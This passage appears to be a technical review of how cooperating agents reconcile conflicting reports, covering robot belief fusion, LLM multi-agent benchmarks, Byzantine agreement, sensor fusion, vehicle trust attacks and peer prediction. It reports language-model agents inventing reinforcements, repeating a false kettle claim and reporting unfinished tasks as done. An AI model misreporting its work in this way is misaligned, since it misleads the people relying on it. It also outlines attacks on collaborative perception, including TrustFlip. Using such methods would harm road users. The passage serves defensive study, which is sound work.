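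| Cup at 10:00 | Cup at 10:05 | Relative probability, given both reports |
|---|---|---|
| table | table | (1 − m) × 0.95 × 0.2 |
| table | sink | m × 0.95 × 0.8 |
| sink | table | m × 0.05 × 0.2 |
| sink | sink | (1 − m) × 0.05 × 0.8 |

Adding the two rows that end in the sink and dividing by the total gives the probability that the cup is there now.

| Probability of a move (m) | Probability that the cup is in the sink |
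|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 80% |

The two locations are equally likely when m is one in six. The robots should therefore believe the later report in a busy kitchen, where m is higher, and the earlier one in an empty house, where it is lower. When m is 50%, the first sighting gives no information about where the cup is now, so the result equals the second robot's accuracy.

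In the split maze, m is zero for the walls, so a later claim about a wall deserves no more weight than an earlier one. The pair's position changes with every agreed move, so the latest correct report of it should replace earlier ones.

### What a record has to hold

A note that reads "cup in sink" isn't enough for this calculation. The record also needs provenance:

- *Time.* This must be the time of the observation. If the first robot mentions its 10:00 sighting at 10:10, its message is the newest but its information is the oldest.
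- *Source.* Besides helping the robots weigh reports and avoid double counting, this lets them withdraw everything that came from a camera that turns out to be faulty.
- *Seen, inferred or passed on.* A robot may guess that the cup is in the sink because breakfast is over. That guess gives some reason to expect a change, but it should not replace a sighting as if it were one.

It also helps to record what else the robot saw. There may be two cups, so the sighting in the sink does not prove that the first cup has moved. A report that the table is now empty would be better evidence.

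Agents also need to distinguish plans from facts. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game for language models, two allies see different parts of the battlefield and exchange messages. In one weak team, Anthropic's Haiku reported reinforcements that did not exist yet, and its ally, DeepSeek Flash, held back its army to wait for them.

### Household robots that talk

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested whether conversation helps two robots keep a shared picture of a house. They used PARTNR, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, such as putting a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then moving both to the kitchen shelves. Both robots, one four-legged and one humanoid, can carry objects, but only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on.

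Some pairs of robots could not send messages, some had to give up a turn to send one, and others could send them without losing a turn. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. A conflict occurred when both robots, planning at the same moment, chose the same action on the same target.

| Condition | Conflicts | Tasks completed | Dialogue turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
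| Silent | 94.1% | 70.6% | 0 |
| A message costs a turn | 1.5% | 52.9% | 3.8 |
| Messages are free | 22.4% | 41.2% | 13.4 |

Across three models, messages that used up a turn reduced conflicts by 41 to 93 percentage points but also lowered the success rate by 5 to 37 points. Lost turns cannot fully explain the lower success rate, since messages that didn't use a turn did not help. Encouraging the robots to talk more did not help either.

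In these conflicts, robots duplicated each other's choices rather than making contradictory claims. Silent robots nearly always did this when they planned together, yet they completed more tasks than robots that had to use a turn to send a message. The paper reports 80 tasks per condition, but all the success rates are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that each condition had only 51 tasks, with 36 successes without messages and 27 with them.

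To find out whether the robots' private models converged, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür used three main measures:

- *Observation convergence* is the number of objects (including rooms and furniture) that both robots have seen, divided by the number that at least one has seen. A variant, *belief convergence*, also counts what each robot has heard about from its partner. The difference between the two measures what the conversation added.
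- *Information novelty* is the share of objects in a message that the sender has seen and the receiver has not.
- *Belief-sensitive messaging* compares how often the sender mentions things that are new to the receiver with how common such things are among everything the sender has seen.

Suppose robot 1 has seen a table, a cup and a lamp, and robot 2 has seen the cup and a sink. Observation convergence is 1/4. If robot 1 mentions the lamp, the message has a novelty of 1 and belief convergence becomes 2/4, so the conversation has added 0.25. Two of the three things robot 1 has seen are new to robot 2, so the third measure is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. If robot 1 instead mentions a kettle neither has seen, belief convergence falls to 1/5 and the novelty is 0.

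When the robots exchanged no messages, they ended with an observation convergence of 0.92, because both had seen most of the house. When sending a message used up a turn, observation convergence was 0.67 and belief convergence was 0.51. About two thirds of the objects the robots mentioned were ones that neither had seen. Without those mentions, the conversation would have raised convergence by 0.19 instead of lowering it. The score for belief-sensitive messaging was also slightly negative (−0.085), and it fell to −0.232 when messages did not use up a turn, partly because the robots kept repeating status reports.

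In one task, the robots had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put them all on a chair in the dining room. Robot 1 first said that the kettle was already in the entryway. Robot 2 reported that it could not find the kettle, but then confirmed that this step was complete. When robot 1 admitted that it did not know where the kettle was, robot 2 repeated the false claim as a correction. They skipped the lamp and the backpack, and finally reported putting the objects on a chair. After 34 messages, they had completed none of the task, while the silent pair had completed 83%. Neither robot had moved the kettle or seen it in the entryway, so a record of who had done so would have contained nothing to support the claim.

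The convergence measures would not reliably detect this kind of failure. In the example above, if robot 2 repeats robot 1's claim about the imaginary kettle, both count as knowing about it, and belief convergence rises from 1/5 to 2/5. The measures also record only which objects a robot knows about, so two robots that believe the same cup is in different places would count as agreeing.

The share of unseen objects also does not measure the rate of false statements, because it includes real objects that the robots have not found yet. In the toy pineapple task, two of the four objects named in a progress report counted as unseen by either robot, but the pair that sent the report completed the task, while the silent pair completed a third of it.

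### Seeing a partner or exchanging records

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, also used PARTNR, but they replaced conversation with exact information. A robot and a simulated human, both run by the same language model, could exchange information whenever they were in the same room. The researchers varied two kinds of exchange separately:

- *Seeing the partner.* Each agent learns what its partner is doing, such as picking up an apple, and adds the objects its partner can currently see to its own record.
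- *Exchanging object knowledge.* The agents merge everything they have learned about the positions and states of objects, including what they saw earlier in other rooms.

When two records differ, the merged record keeps the newer one. This rule is correct here because the agents perceive objects without error, only they can move things, and each records its own actions. Records therefore differ only when something has changed. With an unreliable camera, the rule could let a later misreading overwrite an accurate record.

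The table shows results for three of the four models, on 1,000 tasks each. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of simulator steps.

| Information | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9%, 4,214 | 80.4%, 4,118 | 82.3%, 3,857 |
| Object knowledge | 54.3%, 4,914 | 79.9%, 3,081 | 82.2%, 2,951 |
| Seeing the partner | 58.8%, 4,022 | 81.2%, 3,193 | 83.6%, 3,112 |
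| Both | 62.3%, 3,781 | 81.1%, 2,911 | 82.4%, 2,794 |

Exchanging object knowledge cut the time taken by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek but hardly changed their success rates. Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary rearranging in all four models, for example from 38.2% to 28.1% of actions with DeepSeek. The two kinds of information overlap, because seeing the partner also reveals some of the objects the partner sees.

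Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, scored 6.6 points lower when it received only object knowledge, a drop about three times the standard error of a difference between two runs. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model could not infer why objects had moved, because the merged record did not include who had observed or moved them. This would explain why the drop disappeared when the agents could also see each other. But the researchers did not test a record with names attached, which would show whether the missing names were the cause.

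In the same study, asking agents to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. One possible reason is that an agent that expects its partner to do a job treats it as done and leaves it unfinished.

### Two readings of the same scene

Agents can form different pictures of the environment from the same observation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) studies pairs of agents in which a planner sets intermediate goals and an actor carries them out. Many of the tests used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. In one game, the actor placed a box one column too far to the right. It pushed right twice, instead of right and then up, and could no longer solve the puzzle.

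To find such differences, the researchers had both agents fill in the same form about the current state, without seeing each other's answers. Each field had a fixed set of possible values, so a simple program could compare the forms and report a mismatch if any field differed.

Two copies of Anthropic's Opus 5 disagreed in 26.5% of comparisons when they saw screenshots, and two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol disagreed in 41.6%. With text descriptions, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%. Chance variation between answers does not explain all of the disagreement. On a fixed set of images, the planner and actor disagreed with each other more often than the same role disagreed with itself when asked repeatedly, by 22.8 percentage points for Opus 5.

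At least one mismatch occurred in 85% of the failed attempts the researchers examined. By itself, this is weak evidence that mismatches caused the failures, because a long game offers many chances for one to occur. At a mismatch rate of 41.6%, five independent comparisons would produce at least one mismatch 93% of the time.

A controlled test gives better evidence because it varied only the extra information the actor received, keeping the observation, goal and actor the same. When a goal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol handed control back to the planner 0.4% of the time without extra information and 94.5% of the time with relevant facts about the state. Random facts in the same format had no such effect.

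Their method, ConPAct, uses mismatches to start a discussion:

1. The planner and actor fill in their forms.
2. If definite answers conflict, the program pauses the game and shows both agents the disputed fields and each other's answers.
3. The agents look at the observation again, discuss the dispute and revise their forms, goals or actions.
4. The program checks again, and the game resumes once the forms match or the agents have used up their allowance for discussion.

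Nothing changes during the pause, so the agents only have to revise their beliefs. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the smaller GPT-5.6-terra as actor, the success rate in MiniGrid, a set of grid-world tasks, rose from 38.6% to 54.4%. In Sokoban, all four pairs of models improved, by 3.7 to 11.5 percentage points. On ordinary computer tasks, the gain was only about one percentage point.

Both agents need to take part in resolving mismatches. In Sokoban, the GPT pair resolved 98.0% of its mismatches with the full method, but 37.7% when only the actor could make corrections. It resolved 90.8% when the program did not identify the disputed fields.

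Li and colleagues caution that matching forms can still be wrong. An actor could remove every mismatch by copying the planner's form, including its mistakes, so the researchers also compared the forms with the true state. In models trained with a version of the method, discussion raised the share of Sokoban comparisons in which both forms were identical and correct by 2.7 to 5.1 points, to between 77.7% and 93.5%.

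Supplying true facts helped much more than the results of discussion alone would suggest. When the GPT pair received the correct state from the environment, its success rate in one test rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Real agents seldom have a source of correct state information. The planner and actor also always see the same thing, so the study did not test how the method would work when each agent sees a different part of the environment.

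### Keeping rival claims in memory

When agents cannot settle a conflict immediately, they can keep both claims until they have better evidence, but they then have to remember them. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of language models whose members have different information and must defuse a simulated device together. Teams coped with changes best when the information they needed stayed visible. When they had to remember it, every model succeeded less than half the time.

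*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores several possible conclusions, each with a confidence score, because storing only one can prevent an agent from discovering its own mistake. For example, an agent that records "this service has failed" after a few timeouts may never try the service again, even if it was only overloaded. The system was built for one agent, but two agents could use the same rules for a shared record.

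When new evidence supports a conclusion with score p, the score becomes

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

where Δ is the strength of the evidence, as estimated by a language model. If "cup on table" has a score of 0.8 and another sighting has a strength of 0.5, the new score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If an observation supports a different location, the score for the table drops to 0.25, and the system archives the old value.

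This drop is the same whether the old claim rested on one sighting or ten. A new conclusion also starts with a score of at least 0.7, however weak the evidence. The latest report therefore usually outranks the old claim, which is appropriate when someone has moved a cup but not when a robot has misidentified one. The researchers acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated. The rule also treats a repeated report as new evidence.

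The system still completed 58.7% of the text-based household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 54.0% for the best of six other memory systems and 22.4% without memory. When the researchers planted false conclusions in memory, it corrected nearly twice as many as a system that stored only one conclusion. Keeping alternative conclusions visible seems useful even when their scores are crude.

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) keeps rival claims separate rather than combining them into a score. Each claim names a subject and a property, such as the cup's location, and gives a value, a time, a confidence level, its evidence and its provenance. If two active claims give different values for a property that can have only one, the memory returns both as an explicit conflict. An agent can then choose one or decline to answer. The system never deletes a claim, even when an agent chooses a rival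 one.

To correct a mistake, an agent adds a retraction. It can retract one report or every report with the same content, including any that arrive later. After a revision, the second option prevents a delayed copy of a false report from bringing the mistake back. After an update, however, it could suppress true reports. If the agents retract "cup on table" when someone moves the cup to the sink, the system will also suppress a later report that the cup is back on the table, unless the claims are specific to a time.

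On 282 benchmark questions with conflicting facts, StateFuse and a system that kept only the latest value both answered 97.5% correctly, mostly because the latest fact was usually the right one. A cautious version that declined to answer close conflicts was right on only 64.9%. It gave one fewer wrong answer but 92 fewer correct ones.

StateFuse worked better in 50 artificial tasks in which agents could check some facts before acting. All agents were allowed the same amount of checking. Those that kept rival claims and could decline to choose between them succeeded in every task. Agents that kept the claims but always chose one succeeded in 80% of tasks, and those that kept only the latest claim succeeded in 60%. A plain list of all the values worked as well as StateFuse, so the benefit came from keeping the conflict visible and waiting rather than from its more elaborate design.

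### Planning when robots hold different data

Robots do not need identical beliefs to act together, as long as they choose compatible actions. *Multi-Robot Communication-Aware Cooperative Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Kundu, Rafaeli and Indelman, 2024) calls beliefs *inconsistent* when robots base them on different data, usually because they have not exchanged their latest observations. If each robot then works out the best plan for the whole team, their plans may differ. In one example, two robots heading for the same point each follow their own version of the joint plan and collide.

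Before acting, a robot that uses their method makes three checks:

1. Which joint plan is best, given its own data?
2. Which plan would its partner choose, for every observation the partner might have made?
3. Which plan would the partner expect it to choose, for every observation it might have made itself?

If all three checks select the same plan, the robot can follow it without sending a message. Otherwise, it sends some of its data and checks again.

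Suppose two robots have to take the same corridor, left or right. The evidence they share favors the left by 1.5 on a log-odds scale. Each has made one observation that it has not sent, which shifts the balance by 1 in either direction. Each robot's total is therefore 0.5 or 2.5, so both prefer the left whatever they saw. Each can work out that the other does too, so they go left without a message. If robot 2's observation could shift the balance by 2, its total might be −0.5, and the robots would have to communicate.

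The method guarantees that the robots choose the same plan, but that plan may differ from the one they would choose if they shared all their data. If both unsent observations favor the right, the combined total is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Going right would then be better, but both robots go left.

The checks also take a lot of computation when robots are out of contact for long. With ten possible observations per step, three steps without contact give 1,000 possible sequences to consider. Kundu and colleagues assume that the set of possible observations is finite and that each robot knows what the other has done so far. The guarantee would not hold for a robot that has misjudged its partner's actions.

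### Acting on an outdated picture

An agent can act on old information even after its partner has sent a correction. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents that arranged a shared food order or booking, each for a different person. In each case, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Any agent could edit the shared order, and an agent could complete it before reading its waiting messages.

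In 94–99% of cases across four models, someone had sent the request to the ordering agent before it placed the order. But in only 47–67% of cases was the request in that agent's context when it ordered. The final order met the request 56–68% of the time when the request was in context, and 19–36% of the time when it was not.

These figures do not prove that missing messages caused the failures, since groups that ordered too early may have been careless in other ways. The researchers therefore reran failed orders, changing one thing at a time. They also reran them unchanged, because some would succeed on a second attempt by chance.

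| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and approval by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Making the agents read their messages rescued a larger share of orders than retrying did, by 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Putting one agent in charge made almost no difference, since that agent could also order before it had read everything.

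More than a quarter of the failed orders still went wrong after the agents had read their messages. In another test, Paliskara and colleagues had agents book urgent patients into a full clinic, with the facts about some patients spread over several calls. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5's agents failed to book a patient in time, the agent responsible had all the relevant facts by its last action. It often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

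## When neither agent can check the other

Agents with complementary views can see almost none of the same things, so each has to rely on the other's reports about most of the environment. By contrast, a planner and an actor that disagree about a puzzle position can look at the same screen again.

### The two-agent limit

Suppose two robots have each driven past (2,3) and can't go back. One reports a wall and the other a path. Walls and paths are equally common, the robots err independently, and each is right with the same probability a, whatever the cell holds. Bayesian fusion then gives

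odds of a wall = (0.5 / 0.5) × [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − a) / a] = 1

so the probability of a wall is 50%, however accurate the robots are. Robots that are right 99% of the time contradict each other about only 2% of cells, compared with 48% for robots that are right 60% of the time. But once they do contradict each other, the accurate pair knows no more than the inaccurate one. If walls filled 30% of cells, the two reports would still cancel, leaving a probability of 30%.

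Talking doesn't help unless it adds evidence. Let T be everything the robots say after their first reports. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by

P(T | W, r₁, r₂) / P(T | not W, r₁, r₂)

where W means that there is a wall, and r₁ and r₂ are the first reports. If the robots only repeat themselves, appeal to each other or propose a compromise, T depends on what they have already said and not on the cell. The two probabilities are then equal, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were. Any rule for picking a winner, such as believing the first robot or tossing a coin, is right half the time.

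A robot's stated confidence is evidence that it is right only if it expresses confidence more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the first robot says "I'm certain" in 80% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, while the second never mentions its confidence. If the first robot says it is certain, the odds that it is right double, so the probability rises from 50% to 67%.

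Rereading can be more useful. Suppose both robots kept their camera images and each new reading is independently right 90% of the time. After rereading, both will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of conflicts, both will be wrong in 1%, and they will still disagree in 18%. Real gains are likely to be smaller, because an agent that misreads an image once may well misread it again in the same way.

The tie also disappears if the robots know which of them is more accurate. Davidson and colleagues ask whether agents of unequal ability can recognize the difference and defer to the better one. Two agents may be unable to tell from their own record which of them is more accurate. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, they disagree on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of cells, and they would disagree just as often if their accuracies were reversed. To find out, they need some cells whose contents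 they already know, or a third agent.

### Deferring to the agent that can see

Most reports describe something only one agent has observed, because overlap reduces coverage. Two robots that can inspect 18 cells each will cover a 36-cell maze if they divide it, but only 30 cells if they both inspect the same six. Agents that divide the work efficiently can therefore check few of each other's reports.

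When only agent 1's map shows a cell, how much agent 2 should defer depends on whether agent 1 is reporting what it saw. Suppose walls fill 30% of cells and agent 1 says "wall". If agent 1 saw the cell, its report is right 90% of the time. If it is guessing, it says "wall" 30% of the time, whatever the cell holds.

| Probability that agent 1 is reporting a sighting | Probability of a wall after its report |
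|---|---|
| 100% | 79% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 0% | 30% |

Agent 2 can't tell from the report which row applies. Even a sincere report can be wrong. In the street map game, agent 1 deferred to the only agent that could see the walls, but that agent had swapped its axes.

A small overlap between the agents' maps lets them test each other. Suppose agent 1 reports 18 cells, three of them wrongly, and agent 2 can see four of the 18. If the mistakes fall at random, agent 2 will catch at least one of them 55% of the time, which gives it reason to doubt agent 1's other reports. But an agent that is lying and knows where the maps overlap can escape this check by telling the truth there.

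### Agreement among more agents

A third agent can break a tie, but it also lets a dishonest agent tell its two partners different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many agents a group needs to cope with this. In the coordinated attack problem, the generals are honest but their messengers may not arrive. In the Byzantine generals problem, every message arrives and the receiver knows who sent it, but some of the generals may be traitors.

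In robot terms, an observer looks down a corridor and tells the other robots whether it is clear. Two conditions have to hold:

1. All honest receivers settle on the same value.
2. If the observer is honest, they settle on the value it sent.

Three robots can't guarantee both conditions if one of them may be faulty. Robot A can receive the same messages in two different situations.

| Faulty robot | Observer tells A | Observer tells B | B tells A that the observer said |
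|---|---|---|---|
| B | clear | clear | blocked |
| The observer | clear | blocked | blocked |

In the first situation, the observer is honest, so A has to settle on "clear". A can't distinguish the second situation from the first, so it settles on "clear" there too. By the same reasoning, B has to accept what the observer told it directly, so it settles on "blocked" in the second situation. The two honest robots then hold different values, which violates the first condition.

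In general, a group needs more than 3f agents to tolerate f faulty ones. If a method worked for six agents with two faulty ones, three robots could use it by each simulating two of the six. One faulty robot would control only two simulated agents, so the three robots could tolerate it, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues prove that requiring only approximate agreement does not reduce the number of agents needed.

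Four robots are enough to tolerate one faulty robot. The observer sends its value to the other three, each receiver passes what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If one receiver lies, the other two still have two correct values out of three. If the observer lies, all three receivers have the same three values and therefore the same majority. This takes 3 + 6 = 9 messages. The number grows quickly with more faulty robots. Tolerating two takes seven robots and 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages.

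Digital signatures remove the need for more than 3f agents to tolerate f faulty ones, so three robots can tolerate one faulty robot. If the observer signs its messages, B can no longer misquote it to A. If the observer sends "clear" to A and "blocked" to B, they can detect this by comparing the signed messages, then apply a default they agreed on beforehand.

A signature proves only who made a claim. If an observer misreads the corridor and sends a signed report to everyone, the robots will all agree on the mistake. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only ensure that all honest receivers use the same input, and they recommend several separate sensors for any input that matters. The difference between agreement and truth is clearest with two agents, because the receiver can agree simply by adopting the sender's claim, whether or not it is true.

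### Combining intervals from several sensors

The *Brooks–Iyengar algorithm* combines redundant measurements when some of the sensors may be faulty. Each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value. Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022), in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, describe the steps for n sensors, of which up to f may be faulty:

1. Divide the line wherever an interval starts or ends.
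2. Count how many intervals cover each region.
3. Keep the regions that at least n − f intervals cover.
4. Average the midpoints of those regions, weighting each by its count.

Suppose four sensors measure the distance to a wall that is 10.5 m away. A reports 8–12 m, B reports 9–13 m, C reports 10–14 m, and D, which is faulty, reports 11–20 m. With f = 1, a region must lie within at least three of these intervals.

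| Region | Covered by | Count | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 m | A | 1 | no |
| 9–10 m | A, B | 2 | no |
| 10–11 m | A, B, C | 3 | yes |
| 11–12 m | A, B, C, D | 4 | yes |
| 12–13 m | B, C, D | 3 | yes |
| 13–14 m | C, D | 2 | no |
| 14–20 m | D | 1 | no |

The estimate is

(3 × 10.5 + 4 × 11.5 + 3 × 12.5) / 10 = 11.5 m

D has pulled the estimate slightly too high, but it can't shift it far. If D reported 100–200 m, three intervals would overlap only from 10 to 12 m, and the estimate would be 11 m, whereas a plain average of the four midpoints would be 45.75 m. This limit also keeps the robots' estimates close to each other. If D sent 11–20 m to one robot and 100–200 m to another, their estimates would differ by only 0.5 m.

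With two sensors, the algorithm fails whichever f the designer chooses. Suppose one sensor reports 9–11 m and the other 19–21 m. If f = 0, a region must lie in both intervals, and none does. If f = 1, one interval is enough, so the algorithm keeps both regions and returns 15 m, which is outside both intervals.

Temprana Alonso and colleagues simulated two agents receiving reports from ten sensors, of which one to seven were faulty. The algorithm performed well when up to about a third were faulty. The faulty sensors erred independently, so the simulation did not cover sensors that share a flaw. They also proved that there is a tradeoff between accuracy and agreement. For example, agents that always output the same constant agree perfectly but learn nothing. In the simulation, the linear method that put the most weight on agreement was the least accurate.

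### Trust between vehicles

Connected vehicles can warn one another about objects that only some of them can see. In *collaborative perception*, vehicles share either lists of detected objects or partly processed sensor data, and a receiver combines what they send. A hacked vehicle could hide a real car from the others or report one that doesn't exist. The receiver therefore compares the vehicles' reports where their views overlap, and trusts a vehicle less if its reports keep conflicting with the rest.

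A simple trust score is the average of a *beta distribution*:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α counts evidence for the vehicle and β counts evidence against it, and both might start at 1. Suppose a vehicle makes 100 correct reports about various objects and 10 false ones about a single oncoming car. Its overall trust is 101 / 112, or 90%. Counting only its reports about the oncoming car, its trust is 1 / 12, or 8%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, 2026) call this problem *evidence dilution*. Waiting doesn't necessarily solve it, because the true reports accumulate along with the false ones.

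The SABER method keeps an ordinary trust score for each vehicle but also looks for objects about which one vehicle repeatedly disagrees with the others. For each such object, a running total rises when the vehicle fails to report it despite having declared a field of view that includes it, or reports it without support from others, and falls otherwise. Once the total passes a threshold, the vehicle gets a separate trust score for that object. The vehicle's lowest score then limits its overall trust.

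SABER judges a vehicle's report by comparing it with q, the probability that the object exists according to the other vehicles:

consistency = q if the vehicle reports the object, and 1 − q if it omits it

weight = λ |2q − 1|

The constant λ sets how strongly the evidence counts. If the others are 90% sure there is a car and one vehicle omits it, the consistency is 0.1 and the weight is 0.8λ. If the others are evenly divided, q = 0.5 and the weight is zero, so the report doesn't affect trust.

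Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 cases in simulated traffic, with three to five vehicles and one attacker. Each case had ten normal frames followed by ten frames of attack. The table compares SABER with MATE, an earlier method that pools evidence across objects, on attacks that targeted one object. The last two rows cover one of several attacks on shared sensor data.

| Vehicles share | The attacker | MATE flags attackers | MATE flags honest vehicles | SABER flags attackers | SABER flags honest vehicles |
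|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | hides one | 97.2% | 14.5% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Detected objects | invents one | 11.4% | 10.1% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Sensor data | hides one | 94.7% | 26.0% | 85.9% | 1.3% |
| Sensor data | invents one | 34.3% | 20.7% | 87.6% | 1.4% |

MATE caught more attackers that hid an object, but it also flagged many more honest vehicles. It was weak against invented objects partly because the attacker's own reports supported their existence. SABER leaves the vehicle under assessment out of q. When the researchers included it without changing the threshold, detection fell from 90.3% to 5.5% for hidden objects and from 100% to 0% for invented ones. Part of the drop came from a change in the scale of the scores, but adjusting the threshold did not make up for the drop.

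SABER flagged only about half of the attackers in a weaker attack on sensor data, partly because many of those attacks failed to change the targeted report. It may also miss attacks that last only a frame or two or that switch between objects. It works only if the receiver is honest. If only one honest vehicle can see the object and an equally trusted vehicle contradicts it, SABER can't determine which is right, as the two-agent limit implies.

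### Trusting no vehicle in advance

A receiver's own sensors can also be under attack. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, drop the assumption that any particular vehicle is honest and use the previous moment as a reference instead. Traffic changes little from one frame to the next, so the detected objects should mostly match. The researchers measure this with

similarity = M / (N₁ + N₂ − M)

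where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of objects in the two frames and M is the number that match. If each frame has ten objects and nine match, the similarity is 9 / 11, or 0.82. If only four match, it is 0.25. In their tests, similarity averaged about 0.8 in normal traffic and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

When similarity drops, the method splits the vehicles into two groups and compares what each group detects with the last good frame. If the groups are random, each attacker has a one-in-two chance of being outside a given group, so a group is free of all k attackers with probability of about 1 / 2ᵏ. The share of checks that succeed, η, therefore gives an estimate of k:

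k ≈ log₂(1 / η)

If a quarter of the checks succeed, there are probably two attackers. The most likely suspects are the vehicles that have never belonged to a successful group. Later splits put the current suspects together, which speeds up the search.

With five vehicles, the method identified every attacker, even when four were malicious. With two attackers, it wrongly flagged 6% of honest vehicles. It averaged 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 6.7 and 7.1 for two earlier methods. Telling attackers from honest vehicles took much longer in larger groups, about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20.

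The defense recovered between 79.4% and 86.9% of the detection precision lost to three kinds of attack. One attack reduced precision from 80.7 points to 17.0, and the defense raised it to 68.9. A vehicle working alone scored 56.4, so cooperation was still worthwhile with the defense.

Yu and colleagues don't require a trusted vehicle, but they assume that the first frame is entirely correct. An attacker that is active from the start could corrupt this reference. A small lie could also escape the check. If an attacker hides one car out of ten and nothing else changes, the similarity is 9/10, which is higher than the normal average. SABER is designed for this kind of attack, but it needs a trusted receiver.

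### Honest vehicles that disagree

Both defenses treat a persistent mismatch as a sign of a bad report, but two honest vehicles can see the same object differently from different sides. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called TrustFlip, which uses a physical object at the roadside or on another vehicle to cause such a disagreement. The attacker doesn't need to hack a vehicle or send a false message. When one vehicle's report contradicts the others, the defense lowers the trust placed in that vehicle.

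In the worst case, MATE penalized the targeted honest vehicle in 87.8% of scenarios with the object, up from 12.9% without it. Across the tests, the attack lowered detection precision by up to 6.0 points. The most sensitive defenses tended to be the easiest to mislead, because reacting to a single suspicious object helps them catch lies but also leads them to mistake honest disagreements for lies. A defense that compared whole scenes was hardly affected, but it would overlook many false reports about single objects.

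As a countermeasure, each vehicle runs the same consistency check on its own perception and marks any region that looks suspicious. The others then leave that region out when they calculate trust. This cut the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%, depending on the defense and the object. In the worst case above, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 28.6%, still more than twice the rate without the object.

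Ignoring a disputed region protects the vehicle's reputation but doesn't reveal what is there. A dishonest vehicle could mark a region as uncertain to avoid a penalty. The other vehicles would then ignore its data there, so it couldn't plant a false object, but it could avoid reporting a real one. Liu and colleagues don't resolve how to tell whether a vehicle is uncertain or only pretending to be.

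### Substitutes for a check

The simplest way to break a tie is to go and look, if the answer is worth the time. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that a corridor is blocked. Trying a blocked corridor wastes ten minutes, and a detour takes four minutes longer than a clear corridor. Without more information, the detour is the better choice, since it adds four minutes and trying the corridor adds five on average. If the robot can find out for certain in one minute, the expected delay falls to 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 minutes. Looking is worthwhile as long as it takes less than two minutes. In the split maze, agents can't look, because moving reveals nothing new on their maps and stepping into a wall ends the game.

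A third robot helps if it observes the disputed place for itself. When two equally accurate robots contradict each other, their reports cancel out, so the group has only the third robot's report to go on. If that robot is right 90% of the time, the answer it supports has a 90% probability of being correct. If it only repeats what one of the others told it, the probability stays at 50%.

Three agents can also work out who is more accurate without knowing any correct answers. Let cᵢⱼ be how much more often agents i and j agree than disagree. If walls and paths are equally common, errors are independent, and every agent does better than chance, agent 1's accuracy is

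a₁ = ½ + ½ √(c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃)

For agents that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the formula gives a₁ = 0.9, the first agent's accuracy. But agents need many shared observations to measure these rates, and agents with complementary views have few.

Agents can sometimes test a claim by its consequences instead. Suppose two robots disagree about whether a corridor is blocked, and a third is due to come through it. The third robot has an 80% chance of arriving on time if the corridor is clear, and a 5% chance if it is blocked, because it might find another route. If it arrives on time, the probability of a blockage falls from 50% to about 6%. If it doesn't, the probability rises to about 83%. The more the two predictions differ, the more informative the test is. Yu and colleagues use this kind of test when they compare successive frames,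 assuming that the scene should not have changed much.

### Scoring reports against each other

*Peer prediction* tries to reward honest reports when nobody can verify them, by comparing each agent's reports with another's. Researchers have studied it for tasks such as grading essays and labeling medical images. The obvious rule is to reward two agents whenever their reports match. If both see a maze in which 30% of cells are walls, and each is right 90% of the time, honest reports match on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cells. Honesty is then an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its behavior alone. But if both always report "path" without looking, their reports match every time and they get a larger reward than they would for honesty.

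According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), honest reporting typically isn't the equilibrium with the highest reward, although a carefully chosen scoring rule can make it so when there are only two possible observations. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers agents that observe quality on a fine scale but can report only "high" or "low". When the rule rewards matching reports, agents whose observations fall near the boundary generally gain by shifting toward the answer they expect from others, and this continues until all agents give the same answer.

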